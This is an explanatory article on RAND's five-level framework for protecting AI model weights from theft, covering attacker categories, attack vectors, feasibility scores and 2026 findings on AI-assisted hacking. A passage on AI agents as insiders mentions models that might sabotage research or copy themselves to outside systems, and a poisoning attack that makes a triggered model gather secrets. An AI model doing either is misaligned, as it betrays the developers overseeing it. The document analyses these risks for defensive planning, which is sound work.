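# The RAND five-level framework for securing AI model weights

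## Why RAND wrote a framework for protecting model weights

The RAND five-level framework describes how well an organisation protects an advanced AI model against theft. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published it in May 2024 in the report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories by the resources behind them. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which category a system can probably stop, and lists concrete protections for each level. Developers and governments have since adopted the levels as common terms for discussing model security.

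A language model's weights are the fixed numbers it uses in the very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the output is good. RAND uses the word "weights" for everything a model learns in training, including some parameters that specialists call biases. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, described weights in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as "just a very, very long series of numbers", often billions or even trillions of them. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, the file containing the weights runs to terabytes. Jason Clinton, then chief information security officer at the AI developer Anthropic, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent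 almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

### What a thief gains

Model weights are far more expensive to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. (This is roughly two thirds of a cent per thousand words. RAND's text has a similar figure "per word", evidently a slip.) At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. To use stolen weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

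The developer also loses control over a stolen copy. Customers normally use a model through an application programming interface (API), sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, so the developer can monitor the traffic and cut off anyone who abuses it. The developer can't do either to someone running a copy on their own machines. The refusals that a developer trains into a model do not help much either, because whoever has the weights can train the model further. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that an attacker could almost certainly remove such safeguards for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, which is under $780,000 on the GPT-4 figure.

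In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo discussed the objection that stolen weights soon lose their value because better models arrive within months. He thought this had some force when the concern is competition between countries, though a theft might still save the thief years. He thought it had almost none when the concern is that someone will use a model to do something terrible, such as developing a biological weapon, because a model that can do that remains dangerous after its developer has built a better one.

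A more serious disagreement is over whether anyone should guard weights at all. VentureBeat quoted a policy brief in which researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued that openly available models bring real benefits and that evidence of extra risk from them "remains quite limited". William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to guard weights, given how many capable models anyone could already download. Clinton conceded that the open models of the time did not pose the risks that most concerned him. RAND took no side on which models need protection. Its summary says the work is meant to help defend whichever models someone has judged worth defending, and it lists the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere as a factor to weigh. Where Falcon's argument holds, it is therefore a reason to assign a given model a low security level, but it doesn't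 affect RAND's account of what a high level would require.

### Why weights, and what RAND left out

RAND focused on weights as much because a developer can realistically protect them as because a thief would want them. Other valuable assets can be harder to protect. A model's architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers and researchers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

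Model weights are huge, which makes copying them easier to notice or block. Staff and customers use them constantly, but hardly anyone needs to read them. A program can pass users' questions to the model and return its answers without giving users access to the weights. RAND calls an approved route of this kind a permitted interface.

The number of people with direct read access matters more than intuition suggests. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees with full access and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. If the employees' choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not.

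RAND kept the contrast between weights and know-how in later work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better generally have no single digital form that a defender could isolate. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

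The analysis assumes large language models and similar systems. Their size helps the defender, but the need to keep them available makes defense harder. Paying customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so a commercial developer can't simply lock the weights in a room with no network connection.

RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, where mimicry means reproducing a model by studying its answers. These are threats to confidentiality. RAND set aside integrity (whether someone has tampered with the model) and availability (whether someone can take it offline). It also left out how to respond after a theft and the misuse of a model through legitimate access, so a developer could satisfy every item on RAND's lists and still sell a criminal access to a dangerous model. Openly released models are out of scope too, since there is no point in guarding a file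 that anyone can download.

### How a theft might go

Nevo sketched an attack for Rodriguez and Harris that illustrates most of the framework's security terms. An attacker sends an employee a message, and a flaw in the email program lets the attacker's code run on the employee's laptop when the message is opened. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, or has not yet mitigated, is a *zero-day*. The attacker then moves from the laptop to other machines, perhaps using stolen *credentials* such as passwords and access keys, until one of the machines gives access to the weights. Getting the data out of the system meant to hold it is *exfiltration*.

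An *attack vector* is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, and RAND lists 38 of them. The *attack surface* is everything an attacker could try to exploit. A *threat model* is a defender's picture of who might attack and how. A *red team* is a group that tests the defences by attacking them with permission.

Some attackers can skip the first steps of an attack. An employee with legitimate access is already inside, which is why *insider threat* is a separate subject. Others use a *supply-chain attack* to get in through a supplier. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. Investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Some 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including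 several US government departments. The hack went unnoticed for about 14 months.

The standard answer is *defence in depth*, which means layering protections so that a single failure does not let an attacker in. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. Nevo pointed out that this stops working against an attacker who holds 50 or 100 zero-days, because they may have one for every layer, and the failures are then no longer independent. Encryption also leaves the weights exposed while the model runs, because an ordinary computer must decrypt them to use them. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights and running the model inside a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read.

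### The early leaks

When RAND wrote the framework, nobody had publicly documented a theft of this kind from an AI developer, but there had been two leaks. RAND cites both in its introduction. It says that one irreversibly released a leading model and that the other "arguably" did.

The first leak was of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered to approved researchers and government organisations, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan on 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests. The second leak was of a model from the French company Mistral, which appeared online in January 2024 under the name Miqu. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive,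 Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had released it. The leaked file was a quantised version, which stores the weights as shorter numbers. This affects RAND's argument from size, because a thief who can compress the weights before taking them has less data to transfer.

The Meta and Mistral leaks are weak evidence that attackers can break into a well-defended developer, as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris a few months after the report came out. Meta was giving its model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it openly anyway, and Mistral had been distributing its model fairly freely to clients. In both cases someone with authorised access seems to have passed the file on. The leaks do support the narrower points that a developer can't recall weights once they are public and that any authorised recipient could leak them. RAND relied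 on breaches at intelligence agencies, nuclear facilities, Google and Microsoft to support its claim that determined outsiders could get in.

### Promises without a yardstick

The more direct reason for the framework was that people outside AI companies found it hard to tell what the companies' security commitments meant. Several developers had made these commitments in late 2023 in frontier safety policies, which tie a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, including security.

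OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, shows the problem. If a model's risk before safeguards was "high", OpenAI committed to hardening its security against exfiltration, "as assessed and implemented by the Security team", so the same team would do the work and judge it. OpenAI listed a few measures that "this might require", one of which was simply to give information security controls a higher priority. In a worked example about a highly persuasive model, OpenAI named foreign disinformation groups as likely thieves but did not say what would stop them.

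VentureBeat reported that an American executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to document for the federal government how they protected the weights. Officials who received these documents also had no agreed scale for assessing them. General security standards didn't provide one because, as RAND observed, the best known had moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own needs. That approach is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but it works less well when the public would bear much of the harm and two security teams can read the same guidance and disagree widely about how much protection is enough.

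RAND complained that the safety policies had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures". This is fair to OpenAI's document but a little harsh on Anthropic's, which had an appendix of measures. That appendix, however, came from RAND's own drafts. Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that it was based on "a forthcoming report" by Nevo, Lahav and others. Anthropic's list for its more dangerous category of models includes sweeps of the premises for intruders, a cap on the number of queries per set of credentials, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure attackers into revealing themselves. All three also appear in RAND's published list for SL3. Anthropic's version covered only general themes. It called for "frequent" software updates without giving an interval, and it put off the comprehensive list until RAND had published.

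### From interim report to final version

RAND issued an interim report in 2023 by Nevo, Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny. According to VentureBeat, it described 40 attack vectors. Nevo warned at the time that the industry was "not on track" to protect weights against the attackers it would face in a few years. The final version, from May 2024, described 38. Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley had joined as authors, and Matheny was now listed only in the acknowledgements. Everyone who wrote the final version worked at RAND except Lahav, co-founder and chief executive of the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The work was done in RAND's Meselson Center, which Nevo directed and which studies biological threats and emerging technologies. Gifts from RAND's supporters, who are not named in the report, paid for it.

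Much of the content rests on interviews with 32 people. RAND breaks them down as follows:

| Group | Interviewed |
|---|---|
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
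| Insider-threat experts | 2 |

The largest group is the people who run security at the AI companies, and 18 of the 32 experts worked or had worked at a frontier developer. Clinton is among the experts RAND thanks by name. Company staff were useful to consult because few others know how a developer stores and uses its weights. But many of the people who helped decide what counts as adequate security had employers who would have to pay for it. RAND cautions that not every expert supported every conclusion. It describes the main areas of disagreement without attributing positions to individuals, so readers can't check whether company and government staff tended to disagree.

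RAND's researchers worked in four steps, drawing on written sources as well as the interviews. They first defined the five categories of attacking operation, as thresholds along a continuum. Next they compiled a list of attack methods. They included a method if they found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. In the third step they estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. Experts gave initial scores and then criticised the draft estimates, and some debated them in person at workshops. Finally, the researchers defined a security level to match each category and assigned protections to it, starting from the feasibility scores and revising through further rounds of consultation. RAND says this last step followed no strict formula.

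The experts sometimes disagreed widely. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a few thought ordinary good practice would keep out even the most capable states, while others thought no physically possible measure would. He considered the first view refuted by known attacks and the second overstated, since states are known to have sought some secrets and failed to get them. RAND also checked the experts' scores against known attacks. It disregarded an expert's opinion that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker if such attackers had already carried it out.

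## Five categories of attacking operation

RAND sorts attacking operations into five *operational capacity categories*, numbered OC1 to OC5. An operation is one attack effort with its own people, time, budget and prior access. RAND defines each category by comparison with a team of human specialists. An operation fits the category if it is about as capable as that team or somewhat less capable.

| Category | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and support | Prior access to the target |
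|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: Amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The attacker's own hacking infrastructure | None |
| OC3: Cybercrime syndicates (outsiders) | 10 | Experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks | None |
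| OC3: Insider threats | Not stated | Much less than the outsiders | Not stated | Much less than the outsiders | Much less than the outsiders | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experienced in several fields, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not stated |
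| OC5: Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge in the same fields | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure, plus the same kinds of state help | Built up over decades |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The team is one person in both OC1 and OC2, then grows tenfold at each later step.

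Budget per person is a poor guide to what separates a state from a criminal gang. An OC4 operation has at most $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 each, which would barely cover the salaries of experienced specialists. (RAND does not specify whether the budget includes salaries.) An OC3 gang of ten that spends its $1 million over six months has $200,000 per person-year, twice as much. OC4's advantages are its larger team, its wider range of professions and the help of a state.

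### An operation is not an actor

The same state can run operations in several categories. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few that matter most to the most capable states. The costs make this gap plausible. A hundred OC4 operations at full budget would cost $1 billion, as much as one OC5 operation, and would occupy 10,000 people for a year. RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 such operations in 2011. A budget of that size could fund many $10 million operations but very few $1 billion ones, even if the $1 billion were spread over several years.

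Under RAND's categories, whether a developer is safe from China, for example, depends on how badly China wants the weights. An agency that mounts a routine OC4 operation against a developer this year may mount an OC5 operation next year because the developer has trained a more important model. The developer then faces a stronger attack even though the agency has not become more skilled.

Each category describes a single operation, so it also doesn't show how many operations a developer will face. Suppose a developer's defences stop 95 per cent of OC4 operations, and foreign agencies mount 20 of them independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. RAND gives a similar caution about its ratings of how feasible each attack method is.

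The category names can mislead in the same way. RAND describes each name as an intuitive example of who might belong in the category, but the definition takes precedence. Three intelligence officers working for a month on a small budget are not an OC4 operation just because a state employs them. A criminal gang with 100 specialists and $10 million would exceed OC3, despite that category's name.

### Several dimensions on one scale

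That large gang would still lack legal cover and a state's ability to intercept communications, so it would not quite fit OC4 either. Cases like this arise because RAND put funding, expertise, staff, prior access and infrastructure on a single scale, even though they vary separately. By definition, each category also includes the capacities of all the categories below it, so a system that can stop OC4 operations must also be able to stop OC3 operations.

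Real attackers have more uneven capabilities than the five categories describe. A rich novice may have OC3's money but OC1's skill, and a gifted individual may find zero-days without a team. RAND advises picking the category that fits best, then adjusting the defences where the expected attacker differs from the description.

Other schemes record the dimensions separately. Security teams exchange descriptions of attackers in a standard format called Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), which RAND cites. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), STIX has separate entries for an attacker's type, role and sophistication, with twelve types and seven grades of sophistication. The paper proposes six separate attributes to help developers judge, before they release a model's weights, who might misuse it.

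Six attributes describe an attacker more accurately than one number, but they do not put attackers in order, because one attacker may have more skill and another more money. A developer needs an order to promise protection against a certain class of attacker and everything weaker, and a regulator needs one to compare two developers. RAND's simplification is probably justified for these purposes. It is less suitable for a security team planning its defences, which would do better to start from the attackers it expects.

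### Why criminals and insiders share OC3

The compression is most visible in OC3, which needs two rows in the table. It covers both a hacking gang, which has skill, money and equipment but starts with no access, and a disgruntled employee, who has access but little else. RAND grouped them by the investment needed for robust protection rather than by the attacker's strength. That investment is comparable for both, although the specific measures only partly overlap.

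A measure that stops a single employee from copying the weights also hinders an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, because the two look much alike to the system. Other measures help against only one kind of attacker. Vetting staff, for example, does nothing to stop an outsider from exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in the email program.

The grouping leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, the security level that corresponds to OC2, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The scale also has no separate level for a developer whose defences keep out criminal gangs but who trusts a few hundred employees with the weights. Such a developer has not reached SL3, however good its defences against outsiders are.

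The OC3 ratings are also a composite, because RAND scored each category on each attack method by the member best at that method. They therefore describe an attacker with both a gang's tools and an employee's access, a combination few real members of the category would have.

### Hard cases

If a major intelligence agency gives two officers three weeks to probe a developer's systems as a low-priority task, the staff and time involved fit OC2. RAND explicitly includes untargeted or low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups in that category. But the officers may have access to tools their agency paid for long ago. RAND warns against estimating the cost of an attack from the purchase price of its parts, and gives the example of a $500,000 flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. An agency that already has the flaw can use it again for almost nothing.

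The agency has a reason to hold back, since using a flaw may expose it and make it useless for more important operations. OC2 seems right as long as it does, but if the officers are allowed to use whatever the agency has, the operation is much closer to OC4 despite its tiny staff.

The second case is a senior researcher who steals the weights. A researcher who acts alone out of resentment is an OC3 insider. If a foreign service has recruited the researcher, the operation also includes the officers who manage the researcher and the technicians who advise on avoiding detection, so it belongs in OC4 or OC5. This is consistent with the cumulative rule, because OC4 includes everything in OC3, including insiders. The employer would find it hard to tell which category applies, because it sees only the researcher in both cases.

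North Korea has made a business of a related method. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how operatives of a group called Jasper Sleet get hired for remote jobs by using AI to create false personas and disguise their faces in video interviews. They then use coding assistants to keep up with three or four jobs at once. To the employer, such an operative looks like any other employee. The state probably commits more of its capacity to operatives whose employers have more worth stealing.

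The five categories fit a developer's own government worse than any other attacker. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. It rates a military takeover's chance of success at no more than 20 per cent in an OC4 operation and 20 to 40 per cent in an OC5 one. Those odds may be reasonable for a foreign army, but they would be quite different for a government sending soldiers to a data centre in its own capital, which might also cost less than an OC2 operation. A developer that could stop OC5 operations from abroad might still have no defence against its own state.

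The last case is an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) with authorised access to a developer's internal systems. RAND describes an insider as having a great deal of access but far less skill and fewer resources than a professional gang. An agent might have both the access and the skill, and a developer may run thousands of copies of it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) count models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to cover much of the problem, but their draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

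An AI agent's category depends partly on whom it acts for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which outsiders poison a model's training data so that the model gathers secrets when triggered. The agent is then one of the outsiders' tools, and their operation determines the category. A misaligned agent acting for nobody has no team, budget or deadline to compare with the table. Analysts can categorize it only by asking what human team could do as much, and that question now arises for ordinary attackers too.

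### AI labour on a scale of human labour

RAND described the attacking teams by headcount, time and budget because people did most skilled hacking in 2024. AI now does a good deal of it at low cost.

Two RAND studies of the same exercises show how quickly this changed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them using AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain of tasks, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder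 chains with or without AI.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used models publicly available in April 2026 and prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20, which is under 2% of OC1's $1,000 budget.

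The AI Security Institute has tested models on larger problems by building cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attacker must link many steps together. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range that the institute had built. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April range, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to institute figures given in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

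The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now in response to the result, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

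Safeguards may not hold attackers back for long, either. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly. Someone who stole a leading model's weights would have its capabilities immediately.

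Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. HODL FM reported that Anthropic examined 832 malicious accounts and found that 54 of them, or 6.5 per cent, had used AI to move between machines inside a network after the first break-in. Anthropic said this used to require an attacker with technical knowledge. The company had earlier described a September 2025 spying campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. CSIS argues, however, that the AI-assisted operations with the most impact come from adding AI to established methods on a large scale, not from new capabilities.

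Under RAND's definitions, AI agents move attackers up the scale rather than making it obsolete. An operation belongs in OC3 if it is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months, whether or not any such professionals are involved. A novice with a good agent has very likely passed OC1 in purely digital skill. It is less clear whether such a novice has reached OC3, because an OC3 team can keep an operation going for months against defenders who respond, and the range tests had no such defenders.

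The AI Security Institute's time-horizon measure could in principle be used to compare AI models with these categories. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that it can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of under threefold a year. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend. But the institute's longer estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings. Ten people working for six months put in roughly 10,000 hours, so the measure stops being usable well below OC3.

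AI also does not provide much of what defines the top categories. A model can find a flaw in a program, but it cannot supply legal cover, a tap on the telephone network or an agent recruited twenty years ago. An AI-assisted amateur may therefore have the coding ability of an OC4 team but the physical reach of OC1. Attackers' abilities are more uneven than in 2024, so a single number describes them less well. A developer can also no longer infer much about an attacker's technical skill from its money and staff.

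The effect of AI agents on state attackers may matter more to AI developers than their effect on amateurs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives the difficulty of assembling enough expert-level capacity as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects. If agents relieve that shortage, an agency that could run 100 OC4 operations a year might run several hundred, and attack developers it once considered too unimportant to target. The danger to developers would then grow even though each operation would still be classed as OC4.

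Modelling by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gives this some support. They built nine scenarios around attackers of different operational capacities and estimated how AI changed the expected damage. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, through more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater harm. It did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. The estimates are rough. Human experts assessed the effect of AI in only one scenario. Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts for the other eight, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

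Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's 2024 definitions unchanged in 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues still describe the top adversary as comparable to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. The definitions do not specify whether those people have AI agents. If they mean 2024 teams without agents, the categories stay fixed and attackers move into higher ones as their tools improve, and the best-funded state operations may exceed the top category. If they mean teams with current tools, amateurs remain in OC1, but OC1 becomes more dangerous every year. Either reading works if a defender uses it consistently. The risk is in mixing them, for example by taking OC3 to mean today's criminal gangs while relying on protections that experts chose to stop the gangs of 2024.

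## From attack methods to required defences

The five operational capacity categories describe the resources an attacker has. To choose defences, a developer also needs to know what an attacker can do with those resources. RAND connected the two with a list of 38 attack vectors and its experts' feasibility scores for them.

### Nine categories of attack

| Category | Vectors | Example of a vector | A real case |
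|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the vendor has already fixed | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, or tricking staff into helping | An attacker got into Uber in 2022 with targeted phishing messages. |
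| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Obtaining a secret on which a security protocol depends | In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranians' Google accounts. |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick holding confidential security plans in the street. |
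| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction, or working out the weights from a model's answers | Researchers recovered one component of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet | The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malicious software, from a 15-year period, that used USB devices to cross the gap. |
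| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Getting to a sensitive machine in person | Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at a bank in London. |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromising services or equipment that the target uses | Attackers reached the customer data of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation supplier. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting an agent hired | North Korean operatives take remote jobs under false identities. |

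All the cases except the North Korean one come from RAND's appendix. RAND says the categories are mainly for readability, and they overlap. For example, it lists American and German intelligence's secret purchase of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, as both a deliberate weakening of encryption and a supply-chain attack.

RAND listed an attack method only if evidence or expert testimony indicated that it was real or likely, and if it brought an attacker closer to the weights. It therefore left out training data poisoning and malicious prompts that do not lead to running code. For a few methods, it found no direct evidence of use and gave examples of similar attacks instead.

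The number 38 depends partly on how finely one divides the methods. A single entry covers every kind of configuration error, while armed break-ins and military takeovers have separate entries. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to the theft of algorithmic know-how, they listed vectors separately only if they needed different defences, and ended up with 44 in the same nine categories. A count of vectors is a reasonable guide to how many kinds of defence a developer needs, but not to the total danger, since one common method may matter more than ten rare ones.

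### What the scores mean

Each vector has five feasibility scores, one for each operational capacity category. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

The chance is for one operation by the member of the category that is best at that method. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the security mechanisms available everywhere, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. When a method's purpose is to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target had that defence.

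An attack counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain before they can steal them. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw that lets them run code on a company laptop. The attack has still failed if the laptop has no useful permissions and offers no route towards the weights.

Multiplying the scores does not give the chance of a complete theft, because each score already allows for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks that must come first. For three steps that each score 4, multiplying would give between 22 per cent (0.6³) and 51 per cent (0.8³), but this would count some of the difficulty twice. The scores are better for comparing methods and attackers than for calculating the risk of theft.

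The scores also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. This explains why a military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5. RAND considers seizing a data centre "not too difficult" for a state, whose soldiers train for much harder targets, but it would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation. A low score can therefore mean that an attacker is either unable or unwilling to use a method, and an unwilling attacker may change its mind quickly in a crisis.

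The scores have limited precision. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The published table gives one whole number per cell and doesn't show how much the experts' estimates varied.

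Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five-point scale in 2026 but collected the judgements differently, by asking experts for yes-or-no ratings, combining them and converting the result. These scores depend on how many experts agree as well as on how likely the attack is to work, so comparisons with the 2024 scores need care. If every expert put the chance at 55 per cent and called that feasible, the 2026 method would presumably give a 5, where the 2024 bands give a 3.

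### The allocation rule

RAND's rule for turning scores into requirements is simple. A defence against a vector enters at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. Five examples from RAND's table show how this works:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences enter at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
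| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

A side-channel attack infers secrets from physical traces of computing, such as a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. These traces can reveal the key that decrypts a model, although many experts thought they carried too little data to leak the whole model.

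Counting the vectors that pass different thresholds in RAND's table gives the following totals out of 38:

| Score | Chance of success | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More than 20% | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 or more | More than 40% | 3 | 5 | 19 | 29 | 36 |
| 4 or 5 | More than 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| 5 | More than 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

The rule uses the top row. Amateurs (OC1) can already use ten methods, including all four ways of compromising credentials. They can also leave infected devices where staff will find them. RAND notes that a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180, well within their budget.

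The number of available attack methods increases most at OC3, which adds 14 to the 15 available at OC2. At OC3, a developer first has to plan for bribery, extortion, wiretaps and the theft of a laptop from an employee's home. None of the five human-intelligence methods scores above 1 before OC3. OC4 adds eight more methods, and OC5 adds only the military takeover.

OC5 therefore differs from OC4 mainly in how likely its attacks are to succeed. Scores rise for 24 of the 38 attack vectors, and the number with more than an 80 per cent chance of success rises from nine to 20. The score for getting an agent hired, for example, rises from 3 to 5. A developer moving from SL4 to SL5 mostly has to strengthen defences against vectors it already knows about.

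This pattern depends partly on the threshold. If the rule required a score of at least 3, OC3 would still add the most methods, at 14, but OC4 would add ten and OC5 would add seven, including armed break-ins and attacks on air-gapped networks. OC5 therefore appears to bring almost nothing new only under the looser threshold.

### Eight vectors, or about a dozen?

RAND gives two figures for the number of attack methods available to states but out of reach of non-state attackers. The figure is "about a dozen" in the summary and eight in both the chapter on attack vectors and the conclusion. The chapter defines these methods as vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and above 1 for OC4 or OC5.

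Applied to the table, that definition gives nine:

- deliberate backdoors in the access control system
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls, such as digital locks and cameras
- penetration of hardware security
- armed break-ins
- military takeovers
- getting an agent hired
- attacks that use leverage over the organisation.

Eight of the nine rise above 1 at OC4, and the ninth, military takeover, does so only at OC5.

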